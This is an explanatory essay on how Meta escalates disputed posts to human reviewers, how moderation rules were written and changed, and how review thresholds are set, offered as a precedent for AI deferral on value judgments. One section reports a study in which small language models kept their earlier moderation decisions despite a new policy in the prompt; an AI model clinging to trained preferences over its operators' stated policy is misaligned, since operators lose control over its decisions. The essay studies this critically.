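# Content moderation escalation as a precedent for deferring value judgments at scale

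## How a disputed post reaches a human decision

Content moderation is deciding which posts an online platform leaves up, restricts or removes. On large platforms, software makes most of these decisions. It passes some doubtful posts to human reviewers, who apply detailed written rules. The reviewers can pass the hardest posts to specialists and to the staff who write the rules.

Much moderation software consists of classifiers, which are models trained on earlier human decisions to identify posts that break a given rule. A classifier gives each post a score that estimates how likely it is to break the rule. Deferral means that the machine leaves the decision to a human. Escalation means passing a case to a level with more time, context or authority.

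People who want AI systems to defer to humans on questions of value have few working examples to study, and content moderation is one of the largest. Its operators have already had to choose which cases a machine hands to humans and who has the authority to decide them.

### One post, level by level

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses a word with a history as a racial slur as an example of why some posts need human review. The word can be hate speech from one person and self-empowerment from another. Silver, then Facebook's vice-president of operations, gave this example in *Hard Questions* in 2018. Meta's *How review teams work*, last updated in November 2024, still uses it in nearly the same words, although the company's software improved in those six years.

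Suppose a user writes a post greeting some other people with such a word. Software examines it first. One set of tools catches copies of material that Meta has already found to break its rules, but a newly written post will usually get past those. Classifiers also estimate how likely the post is to break the rules, and the system may then do nothing, show the post to fewer people, remove it, or select it for human review, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). King and Gotimer's *How We Review Content* (2020) explains that the system may remove a post when a violation is nearly certain, and ranks less certain cases for a human team. The greeting should fall in the uncertain range, because the word suggests a violation but the friendly tone makes one less likely. Whether a person sees the post then depends on where the platform sets the cut-offs.

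The post can also enter the queue through a user report, regardless of its score. Any user can report it as a breach of Meta's rules. A user in the European Union can also report it as illegal, and Meta reviews all such notices manually, checking the post against its own rules before considering the law.

The post then goes to a frontline reviewer, who usually works for a contractor and decides queued posts one at a time. Meta routes posts by language or by type of violation, so our greeting should reach someone who reads the language and has trained on the rules about hate. The reviewer sees the post and sometimes the comments around it. Meta may also supply a note on how people use words of this sort, and in some regions a tool highlights known slurs and a pop-up explains what they mean. The reviewer can leave the post up or take it down under the written rules, and records which rule guided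 the decision. They cannot make an exception, even when the rule seems to give a bad result in this case.

A reviewer who cannot settle the post can escalate it. Meta describes the recipients in ordinary review only as subject matter experts on its Global Operations and Content Policy teams. The best source for more detail on who may decide what is the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, which covers a system of extra review for selected accounts and posts. (The Oversight Board hears appeals against Meta's decisions and advises the company on its policies.) In that system, a regional Market Team that knows the language and local setting looks at the post first. If the team finds no violation, the review ends.

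If they do find one, the post may go on to what Meta calls the Early Response Team. Unlike anyone below it, this team can apply escalation-only rules, which Meta reserves for specialist teams because enforcing them takes more context. It can also leave up a post that breaks a rule, either because the public has an interest in seeing it or because it breaks the letter of the rule but not the intent. Meta told the Board that this team lacks language and regional expertise. It works from translations and background that the Market Team supplies. This is awkward for reclaimed slurs, because the people best placed to judge how the writer meant the word have to leave the decision to waive the rule to a team that may be reading the post in translation.

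The policy staff rank above the specialists and write the rules, so they can change how every later reviewer treats the same word. According to the Oversight Board, the Early Response Team may consult them when a post is an extreme edge case, when it carries a significant risk to the company or the community, or when internal teams disagree about it. Lawyers, communications staff and the local public policy team also give their views, and occasionally a case goes to the company's senior leadership. By this stage, much of the context has little to do with the post. Meta told the Board that it weighs legal liability, geopolitical impact and the chance that someone will block the service.

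If Meta instead removed the greeting early on, which is more likely, the author can appeal by asking for another review. A person who reported a post that Meta left up can do the same. If Meta stands by its decision, the author may be able to take the case to the Oversight Board, which is outside the company's chain of command.

The appeal is also the obvious place for the author to supply context that everyone so far has had to guess, such as that the word is their own group's and that the people in the post are old friends. Yet in October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain why they were appealing or provide evidence. The Brussels Times reports in *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* that the Commission has since bound Meta to its promise to add a text box and let users attach up to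 three files, and that the company has four months to do so.

### Three reasons for doubt

A reviewer may hesitate over the greeting because they don't know who wrote it, who it was written to, or whether the writer belongs to the group that the word insults. A reviewer who knew these facts might find the case easy.

The rule itself may also be unclear. For example, the guidance might let members of a group use a slur about themselves but not cover song lyrics, or a friend from outside the group who joins in. Knowing more about the friend wouldn't help a reviewer decide. Someone on the policy team has to add to the guidance, and then the case is easy to decide again, even for people who disagree with the addition.

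Even when a reviewer has all the facts and a rule without gaps, people can still disagree about whether the post should stay up. If it contains a slur, some members of the targeted group may regard the word as theirs to use, while others may be hurt by it no matter who says it. A platform that serves both has to disappoint somebody. Only this conflict of values calls for a value judgment, which is a decision about what matters or what is acceptable that more facts alone would not settle. A platform can investigate missing facts and rewrite unclear rules, but a conflict of values needs someone with a claim to make the choice.

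The route Meta describes does not sort posts by the kind of doubt they raise. A mid-range score looks the same whatever the reason for the doubt. Meta orders the queue by how fast a post is spreading, how severe the possible harm is and how likely a violation is, and a reviewer cannot tell from these what kind of question the post raises. Whatever the question, the reviewer returns a decision and the name of the rule behind it, and Meta uses those labels to train its classifiers. The training data therefore does not distinguish between a guess about a missing fact, a reading of a vague rule and a choice between values.

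According to Silver, Facebook in 2018 wanted to keep reviewers' personal perspectives out entirely, so that in theory "two people reviewing the same posts would always make the same decision". She attributed differences in judgment to policies that were not prescriptive enough. That explains disagreement well when a rule is unclear, but when values conflict, a more prescriptive policy means that the policy team settles the conflict in advance. This may well be sensible with thousands of reviewers, because otherwise a post's fate could depend on who is on shift. But it also means that the policy's drafters make the value judgment and the reviewer who sees the post only carries it out.

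The highest level of escalation is a partial exception. Disagreement between internal teams is one of the grounds for wider consultation there, and a real clash of values would presumably show up as such a disagreement. But the grounds also include risk to the company, and a post has to pass through much of the escalation process before anyone considers consulting more widely.

### Volumes and staff

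After the Oversight Board took on its study in October 2021, Meta told it that the company was making about 100 million enforcement attempts on content every day. The Board observed that even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day.

The 99% was hypothetical and looks too high. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta reported that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so roughly one removal in ten was an error by the company's own measure. This error rate can't be applied directly to the 100 million, because that count is older and includes warning screens as well as removals. The errors are still a small share of everything people post, since Meta removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted that quarter and wrongly removed less than 0.1%.

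Very few flagged posts reach a reviewer with discretion. When Meta briefed the Board, about 0.01% of the content it had identified for enforcement went through cross-check to reviewers who are allowed to apply the contextual rules and allowances. If that percentage applies to the 100 million posts a day, these reviewers receive about 10,000 of them daily. Posts escalated by other paths would add to that number.

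Most of the newer numbers exist because of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It requires the largest services, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to publish moderation figures every six months. These reports must include the make-up and language skills of moderation teams, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Platforms must also file a statement of reasons with a public database for each action that affects a user. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected 630.27 million statements from eight social media platforms for the second half of 2025, or about 3.4 million a day. They found problems of consistency and completeness at all eight, and some platforms gave different figures in their reports and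 in the database, so the numbers are useful for little more than orders of magnitude.

Meta's own breakdown of Facebook removals in the EU from January to June 2025 gives some idea of which removals still involve people. The percentages were calculated by division.

| Rule | Removals | Automated removals | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 10,881,509 | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 2,699,160 | 94% |
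| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 453,083 | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 199,250 | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 75,997 | 11% |
| All removals, including other rules | 23,800,120 | 19,339,681 | 81% |

Slurs come under hateful conduct, where software made about half the removals. The rest, around 470,000 in six months or 2,600 a day, were not automated. The human workload was larger than this, because the table leaves out posts that reviewers examined and left up.

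For the same period, Meta listed 7,932 reviewers for Facebook and Instagram by EU language. About 5,200 of them worked in Spanish or Portuguese. Estonian and Latvian had three reviewers each, Irish had none, and Maltese had one, so only one listed reviewer was available to assess a disputed slur in Maltese. About 4,600 others worldwide handled material such as nudity, which they can judge without knowing the language.

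Staffing has since fallen. Meta's reports for the first half of 2026 list about 5,900 moderators for the EU, down from about 7,700 in March, according to Social Media Today. TikTok's EU staffing fell earlier, from 6,354 moderators in the first half of 2024 (Euronews, 2024) to 3,738 in its August 2026 report, according to Social Media Today. The latest figure is 64 higher than it was half a year before. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review.

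Part of the explanation may be that companies have started to automate human review too. Meta announced in December 2025 that over the next few years it would move review to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and keep human reviewers for the most sensitive and difficult areas. By March 2026 it was beginning to deploy the new systems, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). A greeting that the classifiers cannot settle may now go to another model before a person reads it.

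## Writing the rules reviewers apply, and changing them

A policy team has already made much of the value judgment about the greeting with the slur in it by writing the instructions that the reviewer follows, whether the reviewer is a person or a language model.

Klonick (2018), in *The New Governors*, interviewed people who wrote the first rules for reviewers at Facebook and YouTube. Around 2009, Facebook's reviewers worked from about one page of things to delete. Dave Willner, who led the rewriting of that list, recalled that it included "things like Hitler and naked people" without explaining why. Before then, training had mostly consisted of telling reviewers to take down a post if it made them feel bad.

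### Standards, rules and orange hats

Lawyers would call an instruction like that a standard. "Don't drive too fast" is a standard, because it states a purpose and leaves drivers and police to work out what it means on a given road. A speed limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule. Everyone can apply it easily and get the same answer, but that answer will be wrong on an icy bend. The standard lets an officer account for the ice, but two officers may disagree about what is too fast, and one of them may be prejudiced against certain drivers.

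Willner wanted rules. He told Klonick that the early policies against racist or bullying posts relied on "value judgments", and that forty college students told to delete all racist speech would not agree on what was racist. Facebook's reviewers would soon have much less in common than forty students. In January 2009 the company opened an office in Dublin and began to outsource moderation, and a team in Hyderabad followed. Facebook's users were also spreading well beyond American colleges. A standard works when the people applying it have similar ideas about the value in question, and Facebook could no longer count on that.

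Willner's first rulebook had about 15,000 words, and by 2018 its successor ran to more than eighty pages. He compared the work to technical writing. He said you can't tell people to delete photos with ugly clothes in them, so you have to say "photos with orange hats". Reviewers then don't have to decide what is ugly, but the rule misses photos of ugly scarves and removes photos of nice orange hats.

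YouTube's rules also grew longer. In 2006 a team of ten had a one-page list that covered things like animal abuse and visible nudity. Within months the list grew into a six-page booklet. By 2011, uploads had more than doubled in two years, the company had outsourced much of the reviewing, and the booklet had become a long list of rules and exceptions.

Meta's treatment of slurs shows how a value becomes a rule that reviewers can apply. The value is something like protecting people from contempt for who they are. Meta's public standard bans slurs but allows people to use them about themselves. Regional teams at Meta decide which words count as slurs, according to an analysis by a former Meta employee for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The reviewer is left with two yes-or-no questions: whether the word is on the list, and whether the writer is using it about themselves.

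Those questions leave out much of what made the greeting hard to judge, such as whether the recipients are old friends who use the word all the time. A greeting to other people may not even count as self-referential. Jud Hoffman, who joined Facebook to formalise Willner's rules, told Klonick that a complete ban on the N-word could be insensitive to African Americans, but that it was almost impossible to make the context objective. Paolo Carozza, co-chair of the Oversight Board, similarly says in the Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address 'human rights impact'* that no rule can cover all the ways people use the same word.

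Reviewers and software can also get easy cases wrong. The Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* summarizes eleven rulings from April 2025. One concerns a drag artist's video that Meta removed for a slur, although the artist used the word in exactly the way the exception allows.

Facebook's internal instructions for reviewers came first, and Hoffman and Willner drew on them to write the public Community Standards. Meta still supplements the public rules with unpublished guidelines, according to Platformer's *Inside Meta’s dehumanizing new speech policies for trans people*. Users often don't know even the public rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a short course that lets first-time offenders clear their record. Nearly half of the respondents said they hadn't known the rule they broke.

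### Counting to three

Facebook's old test for threats was meant to protect people from violence without deleting every angry remark. A standard for this would be "remove credible threats", but credibility depends on what the writer intends and is able to do, which a distant reviewer can't find out. Hoffman's team instead had reviewers look for four things in the text: a time, a place, a method and a target. If a post specified any three, Facebook removed it and, where appropriate, notified the authorities. Hoffman described the test in a 2012 talk that Klonick cites.

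Suppose someone writes, "Tomorrow at lunch I'm going to strangle my brother with his own headphones." The post has a time, a method and a target, so reviewers remove it, although nearly everyone would read it as a joke. If a man writes to his former partner, "You remember what happened last time," the message has only a target, so they leave it up, although she may have good reason to be terrified.

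The reviewer applied the rule correctly both times. An audit that compares decisions with the rule would mark both as accurate, and a second reviewer would almost certainly agree with the first. Somebody would have to compare the results with the original purpose to see what the company lost in writing the rule. Agreement between reviewers is therefore not a reliable sign that they are judging well, because a sufficiently mechanical rule can lead them to agree almost perfectly on the wrong answer.

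Bullying was harder, because the relevant facts are mostly absent from the post. Hoffman said that bullying is traditionally defined by a difference in power and a history between two people, and that reviewers can't see either. Facebook generally settled on removing a post if a private individual reported it as being about them and said they didn't like it.

This at least gave the decision to someone who knew the history. But Hoffman was certain that people were gaming it, since anyone can dislike a fair criticism, and he told Klonick that he didn't know whether Facebook had made the right choice. The rule also doesn't help a target who never sees the post or is afraid to report it. In April 2025 the Oversight Board was still asking Meta to improve how it enforces the bullying rules that require targets to report posts themselves.

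Reviewers answering a yes-or-no question also need a default for posts whose meaning is unclear. One of the Board's April cases was a German post saying that the country didn't need any more "gang rape specialists". The writer may have meant immigrants in general, which would be an attack on a protected group, or only the offenders among them. According to the Cato Institute, Meta doesn't assume that unclear content breaks the rules, whereas the Board recommended treating such remarks as attacks on the whole group unless the writer explicitly qualifies them. Cato expects the Board's default to cause significant over-enforcement, meaning the removal of posts that the rules allow. The Board's majority was more worried about the discrimination and violence that such posts encourage around an election. The default Meta chooses will decide a large number of ambiguous posts, and choosing it means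 judging whether it is worse to remove posts wrongly or to leave them up wrongly.

### Moving the line

Meta's policy team consults outside experts on its rules, but many changes start with a single post. In 2007 YouTube removed a video of an Egyptian protester being brutally beaten. The video had no title, and someone other than the victim had posted it, so Nicole Wong, then a senior lawyer at Google, YouTube's owner, could not tell what it was. Once she understood that it documented a human rights abuse, YouTube restored it and, she told Klonick, "had to create another exception to the no-violence rule".

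Meta's best-known wartime exception was much more contentious. On March 10, 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Reuters reported on Meta emails telling moderators to allow some posts they would normally remove. Users in several countries in the region could call for violence against Russian soldiers, except prisoners of war, and against Russians when the context was clearly the invasion. In some countries they could also call for the deaths of the Russian and Belarusian presidents, unless the post named other targets or had two indicators of credibility, such as a location and a method. This exception still counted details, as the old threat test had, but used a different number.

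Meta gave "death to the Russian invaders" as an example of the violent speech it would allow, and said it still banned credible calls for violence against Russian civilians. Within days it limited the exception to Ukraine and ruled out calls for the death of a head of state. Russia opened a criminal case against the company and blocked Instagram. Meta had good reason to make an exception, since without one it would have been deleting angry posts from people under bombardment. But moderators had to learn two versions of the exception in less than a week, and an ambiguous phrase about "Russians" could be allowed under one and banned under the other.

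Mark Zuckerberg announced the largest recent change in a video on January 7, 2025. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) spoke of getting "back to our roots around free expression" and complained that governments and legacy media had pushed for more and more censorship. The same day, Meta rewrote its hate speech policy and renamed it "hateful conduct". Schneider (2025) compared the old and new texts in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*. Meta now explicitly allowed "allegations of mental illness or abnormality" based on gender or sexual orientation, citing political and religious discourse and the casual use of words like "weird". It deleted a statement that hate speech creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion, along with every mention that offline violence might follow. *Meta's recent changes to its hateful conduct community standards place marginalised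 groups* (Sharma, 2025) reports that users could also now call transgender people "it" and refer to women as property.

Meta changed its enforcement at the same time. It stopped scanning for less severe violations and relied on users to report them, keeping automated detection for violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. It also set a much higher confidence threshold for its software to remove a post. These changes make the effect of the new wording harder to measure, because a drop in removals could result from either the wording or the enforcement.

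The announcement came on a Tuesday. Platformer reported that trust and safety employees and contractors began to learn that Thursday what it would mean in practice.

In April the Oversight Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and for not publishing how, if at all, it had first examined their effects on human rights. The Board made 17 recommendations, including that Meta assess the effects on immigrants, LGBTQIA+ people and countries of the Global Majority, and report on progress every six months. It also noted that the new rules hadn't affected the outcome of any of the eleven cases. Those cases therefore offer little help in deciding whether the new rules are better or worse than the old ones.

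Meta announced a smaller change in March 2026. It said it would remove posts about QAnon, a conspiracy movement, and Antifa, a loose network of anti-fascist activists, when the posts also contain signs of a threat. It moved its enforcement against conspiracy networks into its policy on violence and incitement. The decision again depends more on the words of the post, much as in Hoffman's test.

### Old labels and old removals

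New reviewers at Facebook in 2018 had at least 80 hours with a live instructor before hands-on practice, according to Silver. They learned about later changes through policy updates, refresher sessions and coaching. A change as large as the one in January 2025 has to reach thousands of people who have learned to recognise the old violations on sight. Meta apparently had to adjust its instructions again that summer. It reported that its efforts to reduce mistakes had led to an increase in violent and graphic content on Facebook, and that it had responded partly by improving its enforcement guidance.

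Classifiers are a different problem, because they learn from past decisions. If a reviewer removed a 2024 post that called gay people mentally ill, the removal created a training label that was right at the time but has been wrong since January 7, 2025. A removal from the same week for a listed slur is probably still right. Both labels may carry the name of the same rule, in which case someone would have to reread the posts to separate them. Meta could instead discard every label from before the change, but it would lose many that are still right. Replacing those would take longest in languages with one or three reviewers.

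Raising the software's confidence cut-off doesn't solve this, because a classifier trained on the old labels will be most confident about the posts that most clearly broke the old rule. The new rule allows some of those posts, and they would be among the last that a higher cut-off protects.

Penalties also outlast the rules behind them. In late 2025 Meta was reviewing accounts it had banned from Facebook, Instagram and Threads, partly to make sure it wasn't enforcing "policies that no longer exist". Platforms sometimes change a rule to undo earlier removals. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* describes how Meta restored Iranian posts with the slogan "down with Khamenei", which the Board regards as political speech.

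Labels can shift even when the rule stays the same. Meta estimates prevalence, or how often people see forbidden content, by having reviewers label a sample of posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes an increase in violent and graphic content on Facebook to better training for these reviewers. Much the same happened with several categories in the third quarter of 2025, and again in the fourth, when the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. The newer labels are presumably more accurate, but if better training can move the figure by half, a classifier that learned from the older labels has picked up their mistakes along with the policy.

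### Giving a language model the new rule

Language models could avoid the problem of old labels, because a platform can put the new policy in the prompt and the model can apply it the same day. This assumes that the model will follow the policy instead of the ideas about acceptable speech it absorbed in training.

Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, tested this at eBay with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They first had each model mark 500 health claims and 500 social media posts as "remove" or "allow" without a policy. They then supplied a looser or stricter policy and counted how often the model changed its decision. In a second version, they fine-tuned the models, training them further on examples labelled under the new policy.

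In the main results, the models often seemed to resist changes in policy, which Barreto and colleagues call "alignment inertia". With a looser policy in the prompt, the models repeated between 20% and 49% of their original removals. With a stricter policy on health claims, Llama repeated about 90% of its original decisions to allow content. Fine-tuning often seemed to increase this resistance. Under the stricter hate speech policy, the share of decisions that Llama changed fell from 48% with a prompt to 21% after fine-tuning.

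Their measure is seriously flawed, though, because it counts every unchanged decision as resistance, including decisions that the new policy also supports. In the stricter hate speech test, Llama had originally allowed 127 posts. The dataset classes 99 of them as neither hateful nor offensive, and by the study's own scheme the strict policy allows them too, so only 28 decisions should have changed. The following counts are calculated from the published percentages.

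| Llama under the stricter hate speech policy | New policy in the prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Posts it should now remove, and did | 24 of 28 | 22 of 28 |
| Harmless posts it should still allow, but removed | 37 of 99 | 5 of 99 |
| Decisions changed, the study's measure of success | 61 of 127 | 27 of 127 |

By these counts, fine-tuning greatly improved the model, which caught nearly as many offensive posts as before and removed far fewer harmless ones. Under the study's scoring, however, this counts as a loss of control.

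Some resistance remains after this correction. Under the looser hate speech policy, the closest match to what Meta did in 2025, the prompted Llama still removed a third of the merely offensive posts it had removed at first, although the new policy allowed them. For Mistral the figure was 18%. Under the stricter health policy, Llama reversed only 16–17% of its decisions to allow false or partly false claims. Mistral reversed 83% for false claims and 64% for partly false ones, but it also removed 63% of the true claims it had previously allowed, so it may simply have become stricter about everything.

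Both models are small and old by the standards of 2026, and a large platform would probably use something much better. Barreto and colleagues also didn't test human reviewers, who might cling to an old policy just as much. The study is more useful as a warning about how to test. A platform that changes its policy has to score performance separately on posts whose correct answer has changed and posts whose answer hasn't.

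### Enforcement before and after January 2025

Meta's own figures show much less enforcement in the first quarter after the change. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* compares them with the previous quarter's.

| Facebook | October–December 2024 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spam removals | 730 million | 366 million |
| Fake accounts removed | 1.4 billion | 1 billion |
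| Prevalence of violent and graphic content | 0.06–0.07% | 0.09% |
| Prevalence of bullying and harassment | 0.06–0.07% | 0.07–0.08% |

Facebook took action against 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018. The number was 22.5 million in the second quarter of 2020, according to AdExchanger's *The amount of hate speech Facebook found on its platform doubled*. At the time, the company attributed the high figure largely to better automated detection. These counts therefore depend heavily on how hard Facebook looks, and the fall doesn't mean that users are writing 85% less hate speech.

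Meta also says that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the first quarter of 2025 and cut them by more than 75% by the second. In January 2025, it had estimated that one to two of every ten removals in December 2024 might have been wrong. Meta reports in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) that about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of June 2026, which leaves 8–9% wrong.

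Even a fall in the error rate from 20% to 8% would cut mistakes by only 60% if Meta removed the same number of posts. To cut them by 75%, Meta would also have to remove over a third fewer posts, and more than that if the original error rate was nearer 10%. The comparison is rough, because the 75% is for the United States in 2025 and the error rates are global and extend to 2026. But it supports Social Media Today's objection that Meta made fewer mistakes partly because it was enforcing less. The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* reported that Meta still counted 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, which is more than half a million a day.

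These figures are also hard to use for judging a change of policy, because both measure how well Meta enforces its current rules, whatever they are. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines precision as the share of the content the company acted on that broke its rules. Removing a post that called gay people mentally ill was therefore correct in December 2024 but a mistake two months later, when the rules allowed it. Prevalence has the same problem, because the post counted as forbidden content in December but not in February. Meta can therefore report fairly steady prevalence while users see more of what it used to forbid.

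Violent and graphic content should be a better guide, since the January rewrite was mostly about other things. Its prevalence on Facebook roughly tripled, from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributed some of the early increase to its attempts to reduce mistakes, another part to changes in reviewer training and labelling, and the latest increase to real-world events. In between, the figure fell for a quarter after the company adjusted its detection software. Removing less probably caused at least some of the increase, but the changes in labelling make it hard to say how much.

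### Learning or yielding

Supporters of the January changes say they corrected a system that had gone too far. Meta still defends them this way, saying in its *Human rights report* for 2025, published in August 2026, that it wanted to allow more discussion of topics "that are part of mainstream discourse, including immigration and gender". FIRE, an American free-speech group, pointed out that the changes closely matched recommendations it had made in a 2024 report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was also encouraged at first. EFF (2025) supported moves towards freer expression whatever the political motive, and noted that some of the mistakes made by automated flagging had involved heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content.

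The evidence of political pressure is also strong. A few weeks earlier, Brendan Carr, the incoming head of the American communications regulator, had written to Meta accusing it of taking part in a "censorship cartel" and raising the possibility of a government review of its moderation (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Ortutay (2025) reported in *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking* that Zuckerberg named "recent elections" as a catalyst. He complained of too many mistakes and too much censorship, but the company gave no examples of overreach, according to a Reuters report in InnovationAus.

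After reading the new text, EFF concluded that Meta seemed more interested in appeasing the incoming administration than in free expression. Meta had said that people should be able to post what they can say on television or in Congress. EFF's best argument was that Meta applied this principle very selectively, particularly to permit more anti-LGBTQ+ speech. Sharma argues that the changes breach Meta's duties to protect users under Britain's Online Safety Act.

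Politics very likely played a part, given the timing and Zuckerberg's own explanation. But a company can adopt a better rule for a bad reason, so the motive doesn't determine where the line should be. The procedure is easier to assess. When YouTube made its exception in 2007, it could point to a particular video and explain what the old rule had got wrong. In January 2025 Meta changed the treatment of several groups at once, gave the staff who had to apply the changes at most two days' notice before they began to learn the details, and published no assessment of the likely effects. Even a sympathetic critic should worry about this. Inserra (2025), in *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*, praised the changes but wanted them to rest on more than politics, and Meta could easily reverse them after the next election.

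Meta's human rights report says that the company discussed the impact of the January changes with outside groups during 2025. On equality and non-discrimination, Meta commits to forbidding hateful conduct "as defined in our policy", so it would have kept this commitment equally well under the old policy and the new one.

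## Choosing which posts a human reviews

In January 2025, Meta raised the confidence level at which its software removes a post. Some posts that the software would once have removed then had to stay up or go to a reviewer. Moving a cut-off like this can change what happens to a post even if the rule stays the same.

Platforms commonly use two such cut-offs, or thresholds. Software leaves up posts that score below the lower one and removes posts that score above the upper one, and people review the rest. Four numbers are enough to work out where to set the thresholds.

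### Where the thresholds come from

Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rule, L the harm from leaving up a post that breaks it, and R the harm from removing one that doesn't. The expected harm is pL if the software leaves the post up and (1 − p)R if it removes the post. With no reviewers available, removing the post does less expected harm whenever p is above R/(L + R).

A reviewer who is always right avoids both mistakes, but the review itself costs c, which is mostly the reviewer's time. A review is therefore worth paying for when

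min(pL, (1 − p)R) > c.

This puts the lower threshold at c/L and the upper one at 1 − c/R.

Suppose the loss is L = 10 from leaving up a post that breaks the rule, R = 4 from removing one that doesn't, and c = 1 from reviewing a post. If a post has a 5% chance of breaking the rule, leaving it up has an expected loss of 0.5, which is less than the loss from a review. At 30%, the expected loss is 3 from leaving it up and 2.8 from removing it, so a review saves 1.8. At 90%, removing it has an expected loss of only 0.4, which is again less than the loss from a review. A review reduces the expected loss when the probability p of a violation is between 0.10 and 0.75.

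If a reviewer gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not the post breaks the rule, the expected loss with a review is c + e(pL + (1 − p)R). With a 10% error rate, the range of p for which review is worthwhile shrinks to about 0.15 to 0.57. At 30%, the range is about 0.27 to 0.31, and a review reduces the expected loss by at most 0.14, compared with 1.86 for a perfect reviewer. Above 32.5%, the platform in this example would do better to let the software decide everything.

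Even this calculation probably overstates the value of human review, because it assumes reviewers have the same error rate on every post. Posts that are hard for a classifier may well be hard for people too. Reviewers would then make the most errors in the middle of the range, where the calculation values their work most.

| Assumptions | Review when p is between |
|---|---|
| L = 10, R = 4, c = 1, perfect reviewer | 0.10 and 0.75 |
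| The same, but the reviewer errs 10% of the time | 0.15 and 0.57 |
| The same, but the reviewer errs 30% of the time | 0.27 and 0.31 |
| Perfect reviewer, but a review costs 2 | 0.20 and 0.50 |
| Perfect reviewer, with L = 4 and R = 10 | 0.25 and 0.90 |
| Perfect reviewer, with both mistakes ten times as costly | 0.01 and 0.975 |

The data don't determine L and R, so someone has to decide how much worse it is to leave up an insult than to delete a joke. Engineers sometimes do this almost in passing. *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (2024), a machine-learning paper, uses moderation as an example and gives the software 1 point for publishing a harmless post, −0.5 for publishing a hateful one and 0.5 for blocking any post. The numbers are only illustrative, but they make a missed hateful post twice as bad as a blocked harmless one. Software that followed them without human help would block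 any post with more than a one-in-three chance of being hateful.

Meta's change in 2025 resembles an increase in R relative to L. If R and L are swapped in the example, a post with p = 0.8 goes to a reviewer instead of being removed automatically, and a post with p = 0.2 stays up without the review it would have had before. Reviewers have no say in this change, although it settles a question of value for every post near a threshold.

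The thresholds also require the classifier to be calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 30% of the posts it scores at 0.3 really do break the rule. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tried to correct the scores of language models that check chatbot users' prompts and the chatbots' replies. One method, temperature scaling, makes all of a model's scores more or less extreme by a common factor. Another has the model classify a blank space and uses the result to estimate its bias. The blank-space method generally worked better for prompts, while temperature scaling helped more with replies.

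*Safety-Flag* (2026) introduced a benchmark for how reliable and well calibrated language models are as moderators. Calibration makes it easier to set a threshold, but it may not improve the choice of posts to review. Temperature scaling, for instance, keeps posts in the same order, so a harmless post that scored above a harmful one will still score above it.

### Putting the queue in order

If more posts fall between the thresholds than reviewers can read, the platform also has to decide which ones they read first. Meta ranks posts by severity, virality and likelihood of violation, and these factors partly follow from the same calculation. Greater severity raises L. A larger audience raises both L and R, because more people will see a harmful post that stays up or miss a harmless one that is removed, so review is worthwhile over a much wider range of scores.

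Ranking by likelihood of violation is less straightforward. In the first example, a review saves the most at p = 0.29, where removing the post and leaving it up have the same expected harm. Ranking by likelihood puts a post at 0.7 first, although reviewing it would save only 0.2. But a post may stay up while it waits for review, and a likely violation does more expected harm per hour than an unlikely one. This is a reason to review likely violations sooner, even if software could have removed them fairly safely.

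Reporting a post doesn't guarantee that a human will review it. According to Meta, reviewers used to spend most of their time on reported posts, many of them mild or clearly within the rules. Software now resolves some reports automatically.

*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook tested changes to its review queues with a simulator that replays past posts under new settings. The simulator uses records of how long each review took, how many people saw the post over time, and when reviewers were working. An ordinary experiment would have been difficult because reviewers work on several queues, and a change to one affects the others. The published charts use simulated data and hide the scales, so they show the direction of an effect more reliably than its size.

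In one of their examples, reviewers in Texas take over a queue from colleagues in India and the Philippines. The total work rises only 3%, from 1,601 to 1,653 hours, with 1,660 reviewer hours available. But the average time from a post entering the queue to a decision rises about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343. A team with almost no spare time can't keep up with a sudden burst of posts, so one more review can cause long delays for every post behind it.

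The simulator also helped Facebook choose formulas for the order within a queue. For reports that needed a quick answer, the formula was

priority = p(escalate) + α × commit(t).

The first term is the estimated probability that the case will need escalation, and the second grows with the time it has waited. If α is zero, a routine case can wait indefinitely while more urgent ones keep arriving. With a higher α, fewer cases miss their deadline, but urgent ones take longer. Facebook had to decide how much delay to accept for people with ordinary complaints in order to reach the serious ones sooner.

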